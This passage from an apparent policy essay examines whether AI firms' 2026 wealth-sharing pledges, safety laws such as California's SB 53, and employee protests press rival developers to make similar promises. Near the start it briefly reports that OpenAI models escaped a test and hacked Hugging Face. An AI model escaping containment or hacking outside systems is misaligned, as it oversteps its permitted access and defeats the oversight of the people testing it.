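Signers of the Seoul commitments also disagreed about California's SB 53. Anthropic had been promoting legislation of this kind, but OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

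SB 53 did not cover that hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A law can turn an existing practice into a duty and still define that duty too narrowly to cover the first serious case.

### Whether the laws reach outsiders

In principle, all of these laws reach companies that never signed anything. If a new American laboratory overtook every Seoul signer, California would require it to publish a framework once it passed the state's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Until then it would have fewer duties. The revenue test counts a company's affiliates, which could include major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A young company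 with a rich backer might therefore meet the revenue threshold before it earned much itself.

So far, the state laws have mostly imposed duties on companies that had already published frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all done so before SB 53 passed. For them, the main change is that California can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks.

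The laws' effect on Chinese outsiders is less certain. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but SB 53 would cover it only if it had also trained a large enough model and California could enforce the law against it. The European law applies to any company that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU, regardless of where it is based. But a developer can avoid these rules by staying out of the American and European markets. An outsider that earned most of its windfall in China could avoid a Western sharing law in the same way.

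### Why wealth may be different

A company can publish a safety framework without giving up any of its profits. It needs staff to write the document and test its models, but it may benefit from that work, since a serious accident would hurt its business. By contrast, a company that gives away a tenth of its equity loses that wealth permanently.

A pledge to share wealth has more in common with the promise to pause than with the promise to publish. Most signers published a framework, and legislators were willing to require it. But the leading companies weakened their promises to pause as their models grew more capable and competition intensified, and none of the three state laws sets the level of risk at which a company must pause.

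The design of SB 53 would also work badly for a law on sharing wealth. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and penalises the company for breaking it, so a company that promises less has less to violate. If a sharing law required developers to publish and follow a plan for sharing their wealth, a company could comply by planning to share almost nothing. Legislators would have to set the percentage themselves, and the companies would lobby against that much harder than they did against a duty to publish.

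A pledge to share AI profits might hold up better than Anthropic's safety thresholds, which proved hard to apply because nobody could say for certain how dangerous a model was. Profits are much easier to measure, even if a company can hide some of them in subsidiaries, so a signer could not as easily claim it was unclear whether the pledge applied.

Companies would also find it harder to cite their rivals as an excuse not to share. If one developer pauses while others continue, the world may be no safer. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it changed its policy. But if one developer gives $10 billion to the public, people receive $10 billion even if its competitors give nothing, though the developer could still complain that sharing puts it at a disadvantage.

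## Employees, customers and public opinion as pressure on firms that made no promise

No law yet requires AI developers to share a windfall, so a developer that has promised nothing faces pressure only from the people it deals with. Its employees may be the hardest to ignore. Few people can build the most advanced models, and those who can often know their counterparts at rival companies. If a competitor makes a promise they admire, they can leave to join it, refuse some kinds of work, or organise and ask their own managers to match it.

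### What workers will give up for a responsible employer

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether people will work for less if they think well of an employer. She recruited workers for short jobs on two online marketplaces. According to Columbia Business School, these were Elance, for freelancers such as designers and programmers, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pennies. Only some of the workers read about the employer's social responsibility before naming their pay.

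In the first experiment, information about the employer's social responsibility lowered pay demands only marginally on average. The effect was clearer among the best performers, who gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the second, workers who had read such information bid 44% less for the same job.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List created a real firm and studied more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the firm's work as socially oriented attracted 25% more applicants, about the same increase as raising wages by 36%. The people it attracted also worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

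If AI researchers behaved the same way, a firm that hadn't signed would lose applicants, including some of the best, when a rival made a pledge. But these workers were choosing a short job from an employer they knew little about. Accepting 44% less means giving up $22 on a freelancer's $50 job, but $880,000 a year on a researcher's $2 million pay package.

A sharing pledge also differs from the employers' good works because it can come out of the workers' pay. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. If a company gives away a tenth of its equity, an employee whose shares were worth $20 million loses about $2 million. Some employees will accept that, and Anthropic has matched donations that its staff chose to make, but others will prefer a company that gives nothing away.

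A firm that made no pledge can also pay its employees to overlook a rival's. Employees therefore have the most influence before the windfall arrives, while sharing profits would still cost the firm less than raising pay. Suppose the firm has 5,000 employees and must pay each of them an extra $1 million a year to stay, or $5 billion in total. If its annual profits are $10 billion, sharing a tenth of them would cost only $1 billion. But if its profits are $1 trillion, sharing a tenth would cost $100 billion, far more than the raises.

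When unhappy employees leave, the pressure inside a company may fall. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees want it to sign a pledge, and half of them move to a firm that has signed, their old employer can replace them with people who don't mind that it hasn't. The share of its staff who want it to sign then falls from a fifth to a tenth.

Employees who leave can still influence their old employer. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Anthropic later published the first frontier safety policy, and OpenAI followed within months. But few employees can start a company that their old employer has to compete with.

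### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". The signatories were roughly 5% of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company. About a dozen people resigned.

That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It remained free to do other work for the military.

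The protest changed Google's conduct, but the Pentagon found other contractors for Maven. The best known is Palantir, a data company that had built much of its business serving defence and intelligence agencies, and it gained the work that Google gave up. Palantir had made no promise like Google's, and a protest by Google's employees gave it no reason to make one.

Another contract that year is a closer test of whether employees can get their own company to follow a rival's promise. In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Days later, Microsoft employees published an open letter asking their company not to bid. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in 2019, though the Pentagon cancelled it two years later after a long legal fight with Amazon.

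In February 2025, Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after making its promise on weapons. Its AI leaders cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Employees had less power over the company by then. In 2024 it had fired dozens of them after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

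Employees can pressure a reluctant company into making a promise, and the company may then turn down valuable work because of it. But Google could withdraw its promise, and did so after competition had grown and the protest had faded. A sharing pledge that staff won from a reluctant AI developer would need to be backed by a contract to last until there was a windfall to share.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

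In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" unless it complied.

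Employees at rival companies then asked their own managers to keep to the same two limits. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models, The Decoder reported. Separately, nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It had nearly 900 signatures by March, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the number at nearly a thousand.

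The letter's signatories argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. That fear is the main weakness of any promise that only some competitors make. If Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would have had fewer companies to turn to. The letter's organisers had no connection to an AI company, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, so it was not purely a staff revolt. They did verify that the signatories worked at the two companies.

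OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the day after the letter appeared, telling employees in an internal memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. This is unusually good evidence of influence on an outsider, because Altman adopted a competitor's specific terms when writing to his own staff. He may have agreed with Anthropic anyway, but he evidently thought his employees wanted to hear it.

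OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. Altman was already negotiating his own deal with the Pentagon while he was supporting the red lines. He announced it hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Atlantic. OpenAI said its agreement respected both red lines. During the talks, it had tried to enforce them by keeping its models in the cloud, updating its own monitoring and having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

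Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal, citing surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. The brief may have helped Anthropic, which had kept its promise, but it did not oblige Google or OpenAI to do anything.

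OpenAI publicly adopted Anthropic's red lines, and may have written them into its contract, while keeping the Pentagon as a customer. Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to join the Pentagon's classified work that same week. HCAMag reported that rival developers were pursuing or expanding defence deals while their employees protested.

The protest was also smaller than the one in 2018. Alphabet now has about 190,000 employees, so even if all the letter's signers had worked there, they would have made up only about half a percent of its workforce. But people who build frontier models are so valuable to a company that 50 of them could do more damage by leaving than thousands of other staff.

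Employees will probably press firms harder over weapons than over sharing wealth. The two red lines concerned killing and spying, and norms against bodily harm tend to spread best. An employee who asks a company to refuse a military contract also risks little of their own money, whereas one who asks it to give away a tenth of its equity would be giving up part of their own savings and asking every colleague to do the same.

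### What customers and the public want

Customers can push a company away from its promises as well as towards them. When Anthropic refused to give up its limits, the Pentagon, a customer, penalised it by designating it a supply-chain risk. Competitors that accepted the Pentagon's terms could take the business. A government that disliked a sharing pledge could use its purchasing power in the same way.

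Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models, despite a backlash over their cost and restrictions. These businesses evidently valued what the models could do more than they minded the company's policies. A firm that never signed a sharing pledge could expect the same tolerance if its product were as good.

Some buyers resent safety measures that get in their way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has complained that rivals sometimes use its strict biological safeguards against it when they compete for customers. In September the company told customers that its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Cybersecurity interventions would fall by about 60% for some users.

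A sharing pledge would not interrupt anybody's work, so customers would have less reason to object to it, but they would also get nothing from it. Suppose a business earns $3 million a year from using a model made by a firm that hasn't signed, and a signer's model costs the same but is 10% less useful. Switching to support the pledge would lose the business $300,000 a year. Few managers could justify that to shareholders, although a household choosing between two similar chatbots would lose almost nothing by switching.

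Most Americans in Verasight's survey backed a proposed law to share AI wealth by transferring AI company stock. But people who support such a law don't necessarily think worse of a company that hasn't volunteered its shares. Some may want the law because they expect no company to volunteer.

Polls would be more useful for measuring pressure on firms that haven't signed if they tested reactions to individual companies. A pollster could tell some respondents, chosen at random, that a developer had refused to join a pledge, and tell the rest nothing about it. If the first group were less willing to use the company's products, work for it or accept its data centre in their town, the refusal would have measurably hurt the company. Asking what the government should do can't measure this, because government policy would treat signers and non-signers alike.

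### When critics turn on the company that promised

Critics can judge a company by the promises it has made and quote them when it falls short. They can't do this to a competitor that made no promise, so a pledge meant to put pressure on outsiders may put more pressure on the firms that signed it than on the firms that didn't.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*).

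The organisers acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were in the same race. They singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, both signed, even though their institute's panel of experts had graded Anthropic's safety framework above every other company's a few months earlier.

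Some signatories had other reasons to object. They included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. That charge would have been serious even if the company had promised nothing.

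Anthropic's size and the timing of its share sale also help explain the attention. It raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market launch ever, an occasion that critics of any company would have welcomed. Its promises had not always attracted attacks. In September, Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic had largely avoided the public criticism of AI companies, most of which was directed at OpenAI.

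Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Two of his former colleagues publicly confirmed some of what he said. The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to have protected it for years, until people who had joined partly because of that reputation decided it was falling short.

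A company's promises can change how critics see its ordinary business. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One concerned the company's changed safety commitments, but others concerned its $500 billion in deals for computing power and its work on designing its own chips. Few people would be surprised if a rival made similar deals or designed its own chips.

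Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but hurt Anthropic commercially. For example, the company had its first Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thought the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. He also cited Anthropic's support for California's safety law, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and its clash with the Pentagon. He conceded that Anthropic could have better handled some of the matters Calvin raised.

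His list also included Anthropic's commitment of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. In this argument, the fund was a defence against people who already expected a lot from Anthropic. Neither man used it to ask why other developers had not given as much. Critics could also ask why Anthropic gave only 5%.

Amodei argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by acting responsibly, but only if it is at the frontier. A spokesperson repeated this defence to Nolan after the share sale, saying that Anthropic wanted companies to compete on safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers the company's plan deeply flawed but thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

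Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, judges Anthropic by its leaders' own beliefs. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argues that people who choose to build superintelligence because they think they can do it more safely than others have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force that choice. By this standard, critics can demand more of a company that claims more responsibility.

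Close scrutiny of companies that sign a pledge makes the list of signers more trustworthy, but it also keeps reluctant companies off the list. Suppose a promise would bring a company $500 million worth of goodwill, but there is a 20% chance that the company will later weaken it and face criticism that costs $4 billion. The expected loss is $800 million, so the company does better to promise nothing. If the chance were only 10%, the expected loss would be $400 million and the company would gain by making the promise.

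Public criticism may often be a weak deterrent, since most companies that missed their 2020 climate targets escaped notice. Leading AI developers are less likely to escape it because they are few and famous. Even so, a statement criticizing Anthropic did not stop investors from buying its shares the next day. The company's market value later fell from about $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion, but stock prices move for too many reasons for the fall to be good evidence that the criticism hurt the company.

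Criticism of a company that made a promise can also put pressure on its rivals if the critics ask for a law. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful AI, which would apply to every developer, including those that had made no promise.

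## The AI wealth pledges of 2026 and how rivals responded

During 2026, AI companies and their founders made several large offers to share their wealth. They made these offers separately and on different terms, so no company is a party to another's promise. The order of events is the most direct evidence so far on whether one developer's promise can influence another developer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
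|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's founders promise to give away 80% of their shares in the company |
| 6 April | OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund |
| June | SpaceX lists on the stock market; OpenAI files preliminary papers for a listing; President Trump says he will talk to AI executives about "giving back" |
| 2 July | News outlets report that OpenAI has offered the US government a 5% stake and wants other leading firms to do the same |
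| July | SpaceX's president promises shares to 2 million children |
| September | New Treasury rules let donors put shares into children's accounts; OpenAI rules out a listing in 2026; Reuters sees a draft of Anthropic's prospectus |
| 18 October | Anthropic announces a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares |
| 19 October | Elon Musk promises every American child a SpaceX share |
| 26 October | Anthropic makes its prospectus public |
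| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 25 November | SpaceX and Musk raise the promise to two shares per child |

### OpenAI's fund and its 5% offer

OpenAI's proposal began as advice to governments. Its April policy paper recommended a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Oracore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* reports that the fund would invest in AI firms and related businesses and distribute the returns to US citizens. Sam Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription, in an interview described in The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by 9 June, according to its page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

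By July, according to the Financial Times, Altman was floating a more specific plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, which are government-owned investment funds (relayed in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own contribution at between 1% and 5%, and adds that the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year.

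Pearl (2026), in *Rumored Round of Funding Could Make OpenAI More Valuable Than Anthropic Again*, reported that investors were considering a deal in September that would value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion. At that price, a 5% stake would be worth $60 billion. The government would hold the shares and American citizens would benefit.

But OpenAI seems only to have offered its 5% so far. On 20 October, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) still described OpenAI as one of the companies exploring ways to share profits. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would hand over the 5% if its competitors refused.

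### What Anthropic has set aside

Anthropic has already contributed 846.8 million shares to its fund, or 5% of its fully diluted total, which includes shares it may have to issue later. Canelakes (2026) calculates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the contributed shares were worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November.

Anthropic says it made the fund a limited liability company instead of a tax-exempt charity so the fund could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations in any country. The public receives nothing until the fund gives the shares away or sells them to pay for something.

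Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or whom it would support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A month later, the company was still promising details in the coming months and had given no timetable for payments.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 a share at which it first sold shares to the public. With that baseline, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. This resembles the rising rates of the windfall clause, except that the additions depend on the company's value instead of its profits, and the board can decline to make them.

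The announced wording allows two readings, which give very different results if Anthropic becomes much more valuable. Each step could require a rise of half the baseline, which would put the second step at $166, or a rise of 50% over the previous step, which would put it at $186.75.

| Anthropic's value compared with the baseline | Largest stake if each step is half the baseline | Largest stake if each step is 50% above the last |
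|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 13% | 9% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

These are maximums. If the board never uses its discretion, the stake stays at 5% however rich the company becomes. Outside shareholders can't force the board to raise it, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders hold most of the votes for the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) sets out these rights.

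About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff, so a long-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares can direct $4 million to charity. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, the shares may go into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

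The seven founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, more than the fund, but in its prospectus Anthropic calls it only "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. They would lose little power by giving, since together they control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share. Sataua notes that a founder keeps a say in that vote while keeping only 2% of the shares he or she had at the listing.

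Anthropic has said that the fund and the earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to the public benefit. On the figures above, the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match come to only about 10%, so the total must include the founders' 80% pledges, which add about 8%. Almost half of the total that Anthropic counts as committed therefore depends on the seven founders keeping their pledges.

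The company has also promised smaller, fixed amounts, including $200 million to study AI's effects on work and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. In November it committed $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes.

### One SpaceX share per child, then two

On 19 October, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, replied to Anthropic's announcement by saying that he planned to give "shares directly to the public". He then promised one SpaceX share to every child in America and called it the first of many. The shares promised to the country's 72 million children were worth about $10.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Elon Musk, Anthropic pledge to give away billions of dollars in shares*.

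The shares are to go into Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts the government has created for nearly 70 million American children. On 25 November, SpaceX said it would put one newly issued share into each active account, and Musk said he would match it with one of his own. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, notes that the share price had fallen about 13% since October. As a result, doubling the number of promised shares raised their total value by only about three-quarters.

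SpaceX's other shareholders will pay for part of the gift, because issuing new shares makes each existing share a smaller piece of the company. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, estimates that SpaceX's half would dilute existing shareholders by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he would bear about $4 billion of that half and the other shareholders would bear about $5 billion. He would also pay about $9 billion for his own match, and would still control about 82% of the votes.

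Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years, or until the child grows too old for the account's special rules. SpaceX has not said what it means by an "active" account. Parents still have to claim the accounts the government opened automatically, and their children may not qualify until the parents do so. About 27 million accounts held money on 1 December. If SpaceX and Musk gave shares only to those accounts, the gift would be worth about $7 billion instead of nearly $18 billion.

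Musk wrote on 6 December that he hoped to distribute SpaceX's shares "within a week or so" (Tronco, 2026, *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*). He cannot part with his own shares until June 2027. He has also promised every child another share each year, without explaining how. One share per child is about half a percent of SpaceX, so giving away 5% would take ten years.

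Musk's record is a reason for caution. He pledged $1 billion to OpenAI soon after its launch in 2015 but gave $38 million, less than 4% of the pledge.

| Promise | Share of the company | Who would benefit | What could still stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer | 1% to 5% | American citizens | OpenAI has not handed over shares |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, perhaps more later | Not yet decided | Anthropic decides when and to whom it gives |
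| Anthropic's employees and the match | About 5% | Charities that employees choose | Sale restrictions; no payout deadline for some accounts |
| Anthropic's founders | About 8% | Causes that the founders choose | Any founder can withdraw |
| SpaceX's half | About 0.5% | American children | SpaceX has not defined an active account |
| Musk's half | About 0.5% | American children | Musk can't give before June 2027 and could change his mind |

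SpaceX's half is one of the smallest of these pledges, but it may be the first that the giver can't take back. Once a share is in a child's account, it belongs to the child, and its value will rise if SpaceX earns a windfall. This answers part of the sceptics' argument about scale, because a company that gives shares away early doesn't have to be persuaded to honour its promise once it is worth trillions. Anthropic's fund is far larger, but it would offer the same protection only after the shares had left the company's control.

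### Whether Musk copied Anthropic

Musk's promise is the clearest sign in 2026 that one developer's pledge affected another. He commented on Anthropic's fund and made his own promise the next day. He also urged Anthropic to give its shares to the public. Anthropic would not say whether it will, according to *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026).

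But he took almost none of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic put a percentage of the company into a fund it controls, whereas Musk promised a fixed number of shares to individual children. His plan was closer to two earlier pledges. Michael and Susan Dell had promised $250 each to 25 million children through the same accounts. In July, Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and her husband promised one SpaceX share each to more than 2 million children. The Treasury's temporary September rules then allowed the accounts to receive gifts of stock, which Lin thinks may help explain the recent wave of share pledges.

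SpaceX might well have offered shares to more children even if Anthropic had done nothing. Anthropic's announcement probably prompted Musk to speak on 19 October, but the Dells and Shotwell better explain what he offered.

This looks more like rivalry than imitation. An imitator follows another company's example, but Musk presented his own approach as better, writing that giving shares directly to people "is the way". The public can gain if rivals compete over how much they give. Musk raised his offer six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, though he is not reported to have linked the increase to Anthropic. But rivalry is a less dependable motive than a norm, because a founder who gives to outdo a competitor may stop once the competitor does.

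Firms could still imitate other commitments. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) in June that she hoped others would build on the company's fellowship scheme, which is much cheaper to copy than a gift of 5% of a company.

### The recurring 5%

Reports of OpenAI's 5% offer appeared in July, and Anthropic chose 5% in October. Anthropic's leaders must have known about the offer, in which OpenAI called on leading AI companies to give that amount. They may have taken OpenAI's figure as a starting point.

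The match could also be a coincidence. If two companies each picked at random from 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, they would match one time in four. OpenAI's range reportedly began at 1%, and the two companies had different recipients in mind. The figure also doesn't extend to SpaceX, where the two shares per child come to about 1% of the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have taken ideas from each other. Anthropic's founders made their 80% pledge in January, before OpenAI's policy paper. In June, after OpenAI's paper but before the reports of its 5% offer, Anthropic published its own proposals, which listed "equity-sharing" among possible responses to extreme job losses, as TechDefused reported.

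Even if nobody copied Anthropic's 5% figure, it could influence later pledges. Journalists and employees can now ask a developer that offers 1% why it is giving a fifth of the share Anthropic set aside. The figure could also lead some companies to give less, because one that might have given 10% can point to its competitors and stop at 5%.

### A 5% gift and a 50% tax

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% stock tax on the largest AI firms, ten times the share that OpenAI offered. A company worth $1.5 trillion would lose $750 billion under such a law, while a 5% gift would cost it $75 billion. For a company that cared only about money, the gift would be worth making if it lowered the law's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points.

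One company's gift probably couldn't lower the odds that far. If it lowered them by 3 points, the company would save an expected $22.5 billion at a cost of $75 billion. If five companies gave 5% each and together lowered the odds by 15 points, each would save an expected $112.5 billion. Fear of legislation would therefore explain why Altman wanted the other leading firms to join. This explanation also fits the finding by Malhotra and colleagues that voluntary programmes weaken support for a law most when a whole industry takes part.

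The dates fit this explanation less well. If OpenAI had been talking to the White House for over a year, it probably started before Sanders made his proposal. Anthropic's founders also made their pledge months before Trump spoke of "giving back". In January, Dario Amodei gave as his reason the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

Anthropic supported some new laws. Its June proposals included taxes on "relevant companies" and higher taxes on capital gains. But it reserved permanent measures such as a basic income or equity-sharing for an "unprecedented" level of unemployment, above its earlier thresholds of 5% and 10%. American unemployment was then 4.3%, so the company might never have to meet the duty it supported.

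Fear of legislation probably influenced OpenAI's offer more than it influenced the other promises, because OpenAI made its offer to the government. Musk and Shotwell chose accounts named after the president, which may have earned them some goodwill in Washington, but that choice is much weaker evidence that they feared a law.

### Stock market listings

Anthropic announced its fund eight days before it made its prospectus public and a month before it sold shares. It had been preparing the sale for some time, and Reuters had seen a copy of the filing by late September, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). A company that wants to give away 5% of itself has good reason to do so before new investors arrive, because they can then account for the gift in the price they pay and have less cause to complain later. The announcement also let Anthropic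 present itself as generous while it was courting investors.

OpenAI's case is mixed. It had filed preliminary listing papers by 9 June (AP, 2026), less than a month before news of its 5% offer. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) linked the two, but the company's talks with the White House had begun long before the filing. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and a month later the company was still exploring its options. This is consistent with the idea that a coming share sale pushes companies to turn offers into commitments, though two companies are far too few to establish that.

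Shotwell and Musk can't have made their pledges to children in preparation for SpaceX's listing, because the company listed in June, before either of them had promised anything. The listing did make their gifts more practical, since the shares now have a public price and families will eventually be able to sell them.

All these promises also came as hostility to AI was growing. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported Anthropic's and Musk's promises together in that context. Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, described Musk's as the latest attempt by AI leaders to win over a sceptical public. A shared worry about public opinion could have produced several promises in one year even if the companies had ignored each other, but it would not explain why Musk answered Anthropic within about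 a day.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

Google, Meta and Microsoft, the companies that have said least, would provide the best test. They are large American firms of the kind whose equity Altman wanted. According to Euronews' *OpenAI offers the US government a 5% ownership stake* (2026), he wanted Silicon Valley's other giants to follow OpenAI. It is unclear whether any of the three has answered him or made a comparable promise, so it is too early to call them followers or refusers.

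If rivals don't even offer an excuse for not sharing, they probably feel little expectation to share. Silence from a Chinese developer would be weaker evidence of this, because Altman's plan concerned stakes for the US government and Musk's gift is only for American children, so neither gives a Chinese company much to respond to.

Google will pay for part of Anthropic's fund whether or not it makes a pledge of its own. After the share sale, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owned 14.6%. If the fund gives away all its shares, Google would bear roughly $10 billion of the $74 billion cost, and Amazon slightly more. A pledge can therefore take money from a rival that never signed it, if that rival owns shares in the company that did. But Anthropic's pledge affects only what Google earns from Anthropic, not any windfall from Google's own models.

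### How far this is a norm

Musk and Anthropic disagree about how to share AI wealth, but both have said they will share some of it. OpenAI's offer also assumes that AI companies should share their wealth. The heads of these companies have become more willing to say so in public since 2020, when no leading developer had signed the windfall clause. By the end of 2026, two rivals had made promises worth tens of billions of dollars and a third had proposed one.

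The pledges still fall well short of a norm. The developers have not agreed on an amount, a recipient or a date. The promises range from half a percent of a company to 80% of a founder's stake, and none includes a penalty for withdrawing. Musk also put pressure on a company that was already giving when he challenged Anthropic over the form of its gift the day after it set aside 5%. A norm would put at least as much pressure on developers that had offered nothing.

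Most of the promises also favour Americans. OpenAI's fund would pay US citizens, and SpaceX said it wanted ownership to extend to "the next generation of Americans". Anthropic has set no such limit on its fund, but it has not promised people elsewhere a share either. Bostrom's principle was that superintelligence should benefit everyone, and America's 72 million children are less than 1% of the world's population. A Chinese developer could follow Musk's example by giving its shares to Chinese children. The practice would then have spread to an outsider, but people in most countries would still receive nothing.
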